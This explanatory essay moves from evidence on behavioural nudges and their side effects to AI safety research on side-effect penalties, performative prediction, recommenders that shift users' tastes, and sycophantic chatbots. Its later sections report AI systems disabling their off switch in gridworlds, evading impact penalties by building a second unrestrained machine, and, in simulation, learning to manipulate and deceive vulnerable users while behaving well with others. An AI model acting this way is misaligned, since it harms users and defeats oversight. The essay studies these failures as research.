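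Individual nudges can have large effects even when the average effect is near zero. Szaszi and colleagues point out that if the bias is severe, 95% of the effects would lie between about −0.92 and 1.08. Some nudges would then work very well, and others would have nearly as large an effect in the wrong direction.

Replication Index's blog post *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the corrected averages assume effects follow a bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, there must be many negative effects that nobody has published. If instead most nudges do almost nothing and a few do a lot of good, the published results would look much the same, but the true average would be above zero. The objection is fair, but the post then averages only the positive half of each fitted curve, getting 0.26 with one model and 0.44 with another. These figures are less useful to someone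 planning a nudge, who does not know in advance whether its effect will be positive.

Researchers can avoid the problem by studying government *nudge units*, which run behavioural trials for public bodies, because they can count all the units' trials, published or not. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) covers 126 trials on 23 million people, including every trial run by two of the largest units in the United States. The average nudge raised take-up of whatever it promoted by 1.4 percentage points in the nudge units' trials, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

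Excluding one paper lowers the academic average to 6.4 points. That paper reported that telling shoppers that organic and ordinary bananas cost the same tripled the organic share, from 25% to 76%. The bloggers at Data Colada doubt this result, partly because the researchers did not assign shoppers to the comparison group at random.

In the hand-cream town, a nudge that raised buying by 8.7 percentage points among the 200 people in the profile would add about 17 customers and raise overlap from 35% to 41%. A nudge that raised buying by 1.4 points would add about three customers and raise overlap to 36%.

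Newer work hasn't settled the average effect. *Assessing nudge impact* (Hu and colleagues, 2025), which *Emotion Beyond Bias* summarises, pooled 14 meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million people. The average was 0.27 before correction, 0.29 after one correction for publication bias, and 0.004 after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. The second kind of correction can lower the estimate too much. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 0.23 in studies whose researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis later.

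The same statistical choice matters in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026). Hardaker and colleagues reanalysed 144 results on getting people to behave in greener ways without paying them, and found an average effect of zero. But when they corrected only for selective publication, and not for the larger effects in small studies, the evidence favoured neither an effect nor its absence. Most of the 144 results concerned information, appeals and similar methods. For the 11 labelled as nudges in the data set, the main correction reduced the estimate from 0.35 to 0.17 and left it unclear whether there was any effect.

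Defaults, which apply unless a person chooses otherwise, have the best record, but in a meta-analysis that Szaszi and colleagues cite, 17% of default studies found no effect and 3.5% found the opposite of the intended effect. In one study, clinics posted people a pre-booked colonoscopy appointment, and attendance was 22% lower than when people had to book their own.

### What else changes

A study of a nudge cannot detect side effects if it records only the behaviour the nudge was meant to change. *Lack of Efficacy of a Salience Nudge* reports an experiment in which a workplace sign was meant to get people to take low-fat milk instead of full-cream. For the first two weeks they took more low-fat milk, which would have looked like a success if nothing else had been counted. But they also took more full-cream milk, perhaps because the sign reminded them that there was milk, so the sign probably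 added calories.

A nudge can have a *spillover*, an effect on something close to its target. People may also compensate later for what a nudge got them to do. *Effects of Nudges* describes a school experiment in which students who received an award for good attendance later missed more classes than students who received no award. They may have felt they had earned some time off.

A nudge can also move different people in opposite directions, as the slogan does. Many power companies send *home energy reports*, which compare a household's electricity use with its neighbours'. Costa and Kahn found in 2013 that these reports reduced electricity use much more in politically liberal American households than in conservative ones, some of which used more electricity afterwards. A company that looked only at its average saving would miss this difference.

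Other side effects are far from anything people would think to measure. Szaszi and colleagues mention a nudge that took drivers' attention off the road. According to a research summary from HKUST, a university in Hong Kong, people (including policymakers) overestimate how much nudges achieve and then give less support to costlier policies. If so, a nudge that works a little could leave a problem worse than if there had been no nudge.

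Whether the intended change lasts depends on how much people must do to maintain it. A default pension contribution continues until somebody cancels it, while a person who wants to save electricity has to keep switching things off. After the energy reports stop, their effect shrinks by 10% to 20% a year, according to *Emotion Beyond Bias*. At that rate, between a third and three-fifths of it would remain after five years.

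Banerjee (2024), in *It's time we put agency into behavioural public policy*, argues that nudges that work through automatic mental processes leave people unable to make the change their own, so it may fade or people may compensate for it. This is less worrying if nudges also work on people who notice them, and research summarised in *Emotion Beyond Bias* found that telling people about a nudge made no difference to how well it worked. It mattered more whether they already wanted the option it favoured. A firm that hopes to change little else should therefore look for young people who already want hand cream but haven't bought it yet.

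### A difference from what?

A *side effect* is a change that an intervention causes besides the intended one. Identifying it requires a *baseline*, a state of the world to compare the result with. Researchers who study how to stop AI systems from doing accidental damage have compared three baselines.

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was before anyone acted. Comparing against it counts every later change as an effect of the intervention, including changes that would have happened anyway. The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if nobody had ever intervened, which advertising experiments estimate with a holdout group. The *step-by-step inaction* baseline is used to compare, at each decision, taking an action now with doing nothing now, given everything that has already happened.

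Suppose the hand-cream firm runs its campaign with the insulting slogan, and 10 of the older customers who stop buying were about to leave town and would have stopped anyway. A month later the firm apologises, and 20 of the other 30 come back. The table shows how many people's buying differs from each baseline. For step-by-step inaction, the figure is the sum of the changes caused by each decision.

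| Baseline | After the slogan | After the apology |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 100 | 80 |
| Inaction | 90 | 70 |
| Step-by-step inaction | 90 | 110 |

If side effects are measured against the starting state, the ten people who moved count against the campaign. A manager who had to keep this count low would have a reason to stop them from leaving, although their plans are none of the firm's business. Measuring against inaction avoids this mistake and gives the manager credit for the apology. But it would give the manager just as much credit for driving away the 60 new young buyers after collecting the bonus, because without the campaign they would not be customers.

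Under step-by-step inaction, driving the customers away earns no credit and counts as another 60 changes, because doing nothing by then means leaving them as customers. For the same reason, the apology counts as 20 changes, which discourages the firm from repairing the damage. Which of these counts is best depends on whether the manager is more likely to undo something good or something bad.

### Penalties for side effects

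Between 2018 and 2020, researchers turned these comparisons into penalties for AI systems that learn by trial and error. The system earns its usual reward minus a charge for how far it has changed the world:

$$\text{score} = \text{reward} - \beta \times \text{difference from baseline},$$

where β sets how heavily side effects count. The hope was that designers would not have to list everything they wanted the system to leave alone.

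*Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) charges for states of the world that have become harder to get to. If b is the baseline state, s is the actual one and S is the set of all possible states, the penalty is

$$d(s;b) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\max\big(R(b,x) - R(s,x),\,0\big).$$

R(s, x) measures how easily the system could get from s to x. It is 1 if the system is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and otherwise γᴺ, where N is the number of steps needed and γ is slightly less than 1.

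Suppose a vase can be on a table, on the floor or broken, one step is enough to move or break it, and γ is 0.9. The baseline is the vase on the table. Putting it on the floor reduces only the reachability of the table state, from 1 to 0.9, so the penalty is 0.1/3, or about 0.03. Breaking it makes both the table and floor states unreachable, so the penalty is (1 + 0.9)/3, or about 0.63. The irreversible change therefore gets a penalty 19 times as large, without anyone having to specify that vases are valuable.

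Krakovna and colleagues tested the idea in *gridworlds*, small simulated boards on which a program moves from square to square. In one, a vase on a conveyor belt will fall off the end and break, and the program earns a reward for taking it off the belt. With inaction as the baseline, the program took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. In another, a belt carries sushi to a person waiting to eat it. With the starting state as the baseline, the program stopped the person from getting the sushi. Relative reachability combined with step-by-step inaction avoided both failures.

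*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) charges for changes in what the system could achieve if it had other goals. For an action a in state s, the penalty before scaling is

$$\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the system could expect for some other goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, so the baseline is step-by-step inaction.

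The hand-cream firm's other goals could be selling products it might one day want to offer, such as razors for young people or walking sticks for older ones. If the slogan would raise its possible razor sales from 50 to 70 and reduce its possible walking-stick sales from 40 to 10, the penalty is 20 + 30, or 50. Counting gains as well as losses matters when a system can gain power. In one gridworld, the program could disable its own off switch. A version penalised only for losses did so, while the full penalty prevented it. The version with the full penalty also passed the other four tests, using other goals that the researchers had generated at random.

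Both formulas measure what the system can still do, and they reflect other people's interests only indirectly. If the older residents feel insulted by the slogan but would still buy walking sticks from the firm, the insult adds nothing to this penalty.

The results partly carried over to larger simulations. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used worlds based on the Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. One randomly generated goal was enough to reduce the damage while the program still did its task. But Armstrong argued the same year that a capable system could avoid such penalties by building a second machine to pursue the original goal without restraint and keep the first system's measured abilities where they would have been anyway. In 2021 Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans pointed out that designers still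 have to choose a baseline, a measure of difference and a value for β, and a poor choice of any of them can spoil the result.

The KL penalty on chatbots, by contrast, limits changes to a model's answers but does not measure how those answers affect readers.

### Penalising everything, or only what is on the list

A penalty on all change also penalises the intended change. In the hand-cream table, 60 of the 90 changes under the inaction baseline are the young buyers the campaign was meant to win.

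Suppose the owner deducts a fixed number of points from the manager's overlap score for each person whose buying a campaign changes. With the ten movers gone, overlap would be 36% without any advertising. The plain campaign raises it to 60% and changes 60 people's buying, while the slogan raises it to 68% and changes 90 people's.

| Points deducted per person changed | No campaign | Plain campaign | Slogan | Manager's best choice |
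|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | +12.0 | +14.2 | Slogan |
| 0.3 | 0 | +6.0 | +5.2 | Plain campaign |
| 0.5 | 0 | −6.0 | −12.8 | No campaign |

The scores are gains over doing nothing. The plain campaign scores best only if the deduction is between about 0.27 and 0.40 points. An owner who knew enough to choose a deduction in that range could probably have told the manager not to insult anyone.

The obvious fix is to exempt the new young buyers and penalise only unwanted changes, such as existing customers leaving. This works well against the slogan. Deducting 0.3 points for each customer the slogan drives away turns its lead of about eight points over the plain campaign into a small deficit, while the plain campaign keeps its full gain.

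However, the owner now has to list the side effects. A list of customers who leave omits drivers who take their eyes off the road to read a poster, and older people who never bought the cream but have to walk past the slogan every day. The researchers who put up the milk sign found the extra full-cream milk because they counted it. If they had left it off their list, a penalty on listed side effects would have been zero.

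The general penalties were meant to remove the need for a list, but relative reachability still needs a description of the possible states of the world. If that description does not record whether older residents feel insulted, the penalty cannot detect that the slogan has changed this, whatever baseline it uses. Randomly chosen goals may cover most of what matters on a small board, but there is less reason to expect them to do so in a town.

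### When rough safeguards are enough

A manager could reasonably reply that a hand-cream campaign doesn't need any of this. The firm can put up the posters in one street, ask a few older customers what they think, and take the posters down if people object. If the intervention is small, a badly chosen baseline can only lead the firm to misjudge a small change. If it is easy to undo, the firm loses little more than the time it takes to notice a mistake.

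This is a good reply for many nudges. The milk sign's unwanted effect was over in two weeks. A canteen that puts its fruit at eye level can move it back the same afternoon, so calculating the reachability of every possible lunch would be a waste of effort.

But an intervention can be easier to undo than its effects. In the example above, the firm can take down its posters in a morning, yet a third of the customers the slogan drove away did not return even after an apology. Someone who misses cancer screening because of a badly designed appointment letter may not get another chance to catch the disease early.

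Small side effects are also hard to notice. Hardaker and colleagues calculate that a trial needs at least 40,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.028, the average they report for large studies before correcting for bias. A side effect of that size would be just as hard to detect, and the hand-cream town has only 1,000 people. The manager can ask people whether they feel insulted, but there are many side effects that people could not report if asked.

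The side effects of nudges can add up when many firms nudge at once. Oliver Braganza's *Nudging society to consume* (2025) examines the aggregate consequences of nudges towards consumption. Suppose 200 firms each nudge the average household into spending an extra 0.05% of its income. No household would notice any one of these nudges, but together the extra spending would total 10% of the average household's income. The firms would not detect this total in their own experiments, because each firm's holdout group would still see nudges from the other 199.

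## AI systems that change the people they serve

A recommender system is a program that chooses what appears in a user's social-media or video feed. It nudges the same user many times a day and learns from each response. Firms usually score these systems on *engagement*, meaning clicks, viewing time and other signs of interest. If P is the set of items the system expects a user to click and T is the set the user does click, the system can increase the overlap by learning the user's tastes or by changing them.

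Developers who select AI systems only for accuracy can unintentionally select ones that change their users' interests. Suppose a news app predicts whether readers will choose sport or politics, and they choose between the two at random, so its best guess is right half the time. The developers try several versions that differ slightly by chance, and one of them shows a little more politics. After a few months, its readers have got used to politics and choose it 70% of the time, so a guess of "politics" is right 70% of the time. The developers keep this version because it is the most accurate, and base the next versions on it.

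### The Predict-O-Matic

In 2019 Demski explored pure prediction in a short story about a machine called the Predict-O-Matic. The machine answers questions about the future and is trained only to make its answers more accurate. If it announces that shares will rise, people will buy them, which makes them rise. An intern argues that several answers could each come true if announced, so something must determine which one the machine gives. A mathematician objects that the training may never settle on any of them.

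It can matter a great deal which answer the machine gives. In an example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a newspaper publishes the probability, p, that a bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual probability of a run is then

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

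A forecaster could honestly publish 10%, 60% or 90%, because each matches the probability that results from publishing it. The table shows the expected squared error of these three forecasts and two others.

| Forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

A forecaster who cares only about this score will announce that a run is certain, which makes a run 95% likely. The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, also favours a run, and the forecast that scores best is about 97%.

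A different score would not solve the problem in general. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if a forecaster with no influence on events always does best by being honest. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every such rule there are cases where the only honest forecast scores worse than another forecast. For yes-or-no questions, if the forecaster's influence is limited, one can design a rule that makes the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as one likes. This is impossible for questions with three or more possible answers. Even an honest forecast might not save the bank, since 90% is an honest forecast too.

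Whether a real machine would give such answers depends on its training. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that by default it would not. On this view, the machine models itself as one more object in the world, and cannot take its own answer into account because that answer has not yet been computed. One commenter replied that training favours simple models, and that using the same machinery for prediction and self-modelling is simpler.

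Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, thought the data mattered more. If the machine's answers affect the outcomes its developers then train it on, training will tend to keep versions whose answers come true. If it learns only from records it could not have affected, and then stops learning, it probably won't behave this way.

Demski's reply to John_Maxwell describes how the change can happen without any search for self-fulfilling answers. Suppose someone often asks the machine what they are going to do, and usually does what it predicts. At first it predicts them as it would anybody else. Following its predictions makes their behaviour a little more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and their behaviour becomes more regular still. Demski says that the person and the machine together optimise, although neither is aiming at the result. This requires only that people act on the machine's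 answers and that it keeps learning from what they do, so it can happen even if the machine has no plan or knowledge of itself.

One precaution is to break that second link. Armstrong and a co-author proposed sealing some answers at random and scoring the machine only on those. Since nobody reads a sealed answer before the outcome is known, the machine cannot raise its score by influencing the reader. This might work for the bank but would not work for a feed scored on clicks, because nobody can click on stories they never see.

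### When short-sighted training fails

Another precaution is to make the system short-sighted. A recommender rewarded only for the next click gains nothing by giving up a click now to make a reader more predictable later. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that this protection can fail when developers change the training method, even if they still score the system the same way.

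In one of their tests, a program plays a game against its own previous move. The table shows its reward.

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers a program's reward by half a point now and raises it by one point on the next move. A program that maximises only its present reward should therefore defect, and with ordinary training the programs almost always did.

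The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a program side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy still learned only from its present reward, but many now cooperated. A copy that had cooperated on its previous move had a higher reward when the copies were compared, so it was less likely to be replaced. Cooperation was most common with large populations and frequent comparisons.

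Q-learning, a different method, could fail without any such competition. In three of five runs, the program cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. It rarely changed its move, so when it cooperated it had usually cooperated the time before, and it credited the current move with a reward produced by the previous one.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article to one type of reader increased that type's interest in the topic, and how often readers came back depended on how much they liked the top story. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and both the readers' interests and the mix of readers changed faster. Once accuracy passed 60%, population-based training also changed readers more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy.

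After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. The recommender had driven away the others, as the hand-cream manager drove away the older customers. Fybish and Susnjak point out that a group that shrinks this way can disappear from the training data, so a firm that relies on that data might not notice whom it has lost.

The researchers built these effects into the simulation, so the results don't measure how much real feeds change people. They show that a firm could increase the effect just by adopting a more powerful training method. As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each copy to a different environment at every step, so that another copy benefited from its earlier moves. This greatly reduced cooperation in the game, though not always to zero. It did not work well in the news simulation.

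### Simulated users whose tastes change

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders designed to look ahead. They represented each simulated user's taste as an angle on a circle. Users' tastes started near 130°. In two other regions of the circle, users chose less randomly, which made them easier to engage. A recommender trained to maximise total engagement over time drove users' tastes into one of these regions. A short-sighted recommender had a similar but weaker effect.

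The researchers valued the items that users chose in three ways: by the users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. The random feed stood in for having no recommender, similar to the inaction baseline used to measure side effects.

| Recommender | Value by tastes at the time | Value by initial tastes | Value by random-feed tastes |
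|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, trained on all three values | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender has the highest engagement (first column), but users with their original preferences would have found its choices worthless. The third recommender does much better in the other two columns, as expected, because it was trained on them. Its drop in engagement is more informative. Engagement is 30% lower than with the ordinary long-term recommender, but only 8% lower than with the short-sighted one. A firm already using a long-term recommender would probably find 30% a lot to give up.

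A real firm cannot see its users' tastes, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each. The model could then estimate how a new recommender would affect people before anyone used it. It ranked the long-term recommenders correctly but overestimated a harmful one, putting the sum of its three values at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A firm that required a score of at least 5 would have approved that recommender.

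The researchers deliberately chose conditions in which a long-term recommender would gain from changing people's tastes. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice.

### Chatbots that learn to flatter

A chatbot can change people more directly, because it can talk them into being satisfied. If it is trained on people's judgements of its answers, it can earn a good judgement by being right or by seeming right. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lists flattery, an authoritative tone and hiding information among the ways to seem right. Telling people what they want to hear is known as *sycophancy*.

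Firms have also become interested in training language models on feedback from ordinary users, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tried this with simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving properly with the others.

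This makes the problem hard to detect. A tester who reads conversations with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users. Average ratings would not help, because 98% of users have nothing to complain about and the system may have persuaded the rest to give high ratings.

These 2024 results come from simulated users, but a milder version of the problem has since reached the public. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. The company said the update's changes included an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People noticed the flattery within days, probably because it affected so many of them, and a model that flattered only one user in fifty might have stayed in use much longer.

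### Whose preferences should count?

The owner of the hand-cream firm could check a campaign by counting refunds, because the adverts did not change what satisfied customers. If an AI system can change what satisfies people, their satisfaction is no longer an independent check on it.

Carroll and colleagues imagine a user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later she tells it to forget that request and order her a burger. It is unclear which request the assistant should follow. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might avoid the conflict by soothing her worries about her health, since this is easier than changing her diet. She would end up truly satisfied, but in a way that would have horrified her when she made the first request.

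To compare ways of judging such cases, let θ be a person's state of mind, including their preferences and beliefs, and let R_θ(a) be how good an action a looks to someone in that state. If the person's state at step t is θ_t, then over H steps we could judge a system by the person's initial, current or final state:

$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(a_t), \qquad U_{\text{current}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(a_t), \qquad U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(a_t).$$

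In another of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob as he is now rates each showing at −100. But once he has seen one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each showing at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his old self. Suppose doing nothing is always worth 0 and the system has five days.

| Whose preferences judge the result | Score for five days of conspiracy theories | What the system should do |
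|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | −500 | Leave him alone |
| Bob on each day | +300 | Show them every day |
| Bob at the end | +500 | Show them every day |

Judging by final preferences is the most dangerous of the three, because it ignores anything the person objected to while their preferences were changing. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on people's judgements comes close to doing this, since people judge an answer after it has affected them.

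Judging by current preferences resembles how firms train long-term recommenders. Under this method, Bob's first objection counts, but later gains soon outweigh it. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for systems that can change a person once and permanently. If the best average score is higher after the change than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change.

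Going by initial preferences gives the right answer for Bob, but only because he starts out sensible. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, an assistant following the same rule would keep him one, and would pull him back if he lost interest. The rule can also require the assistant to change a person in a way they will regret. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him until he becomes a poet, and will keep encouraging him after he has come to hate it.

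One compromise is to limit how far ahead the system plans. The system only starts to gain from the conspiracy theories on the third day, so it would gain nothing from them if it looked only one or two days ahead. But clickbait brings an immediate gain and loses the reader's trust later, so a short-sighted system will choose it even where one that planned further ahead might not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

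Another idea is to judge the system by the preferences the person would have had without it. This allows for changes that would have happened anyway. However, a therapy chatbot would then be judged by the preferences of someone who had never had the therapy. Under this rule, the system would also still push the unhappy poet into poetry, because his ambition would have lasted if nobody had acted on it. A stricter rule would forbid the system from changing anyone's preferences, but in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, the system would then have to do nothing.

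Or the designers could decide which preferences are the right ones, perhaps those the person would have without biases. This works if they choose well, but it requires them to make a moral judgement on the person's behalf. Even the right preferences can produce an outcome the person will hate, as the poet's did.

### Influence that people would accept

A system that never changed anybody would be useless for some purposes. People go to teachers and therapists partly to change, and a good news service changes what its readers believe. Krueger and colleagues distinguish removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences from giving it an incentive to preserve them. Removing the incentive is often better, because people should be free to change their minds in response to a good argument or new evidence.

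Carroll and colleagues propose a test that allows some influence, which they call *unambiguous desirability*. Let EU_θ(π) be the total score that a person in state θ would expect from a system that behaves according to π. The system passes if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\text{doing nothing}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ the person could reach.}$$

Each possible future self of the person must consider the system at least as good as having no system. Among the systems that meet this condition, the designers choose one that cannot be improved for one possible self without making it worse for another.

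Suppose a girl rates a term of reading lessons at −2 for the boredom and +5 for being able to read. The keen reader she would become rates the lessons at +1 and being able to read at +10. Both totals are positive, so a reading tutor passes the test, even though it will change what she enjoys. But if the girl sees no value in reading, her total is −2 and the tutor fails, although most parents would want her to have the lessons. Carroll and colleagues accept that the test is very cautious, and that often only doing nothing will pass. In that case, they say, designers may need to ask whether they should build the system at all.

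Scores like these also leave out details that affect whether influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues observe that the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence seems welcome. Suppose the assistant takes Bob to the opera instead of showing him conspiracy theories. He hates the first evening and loves all the others. The scores are the same, so the test forbids this too, but few people would call it manipulation to persuade a friend to try opera.

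The difference seems to be in how Bob changes. He comes to like conspiracy theories by being led to believe false things, but he comes to like opera by hearing it. A better test would therefore also check whether the assistant's influence depends on deceiving him, and whether he can see what it is doing and tell it to stop.

As a related improvement, Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people express preferences about how their preferences change. Bob might say that he is happy to acquire new tastes but does not want anyone to mislead him. Alice in effect did this when she told her assistant to refuse her later requests. An assistant that can change people's other preferences may be able to change these preferences too, so someone would have to record them before it starts work. Even then, a person should be able to revise them after hearing a good argument, and the assistant should not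 decide whether the argument was good.
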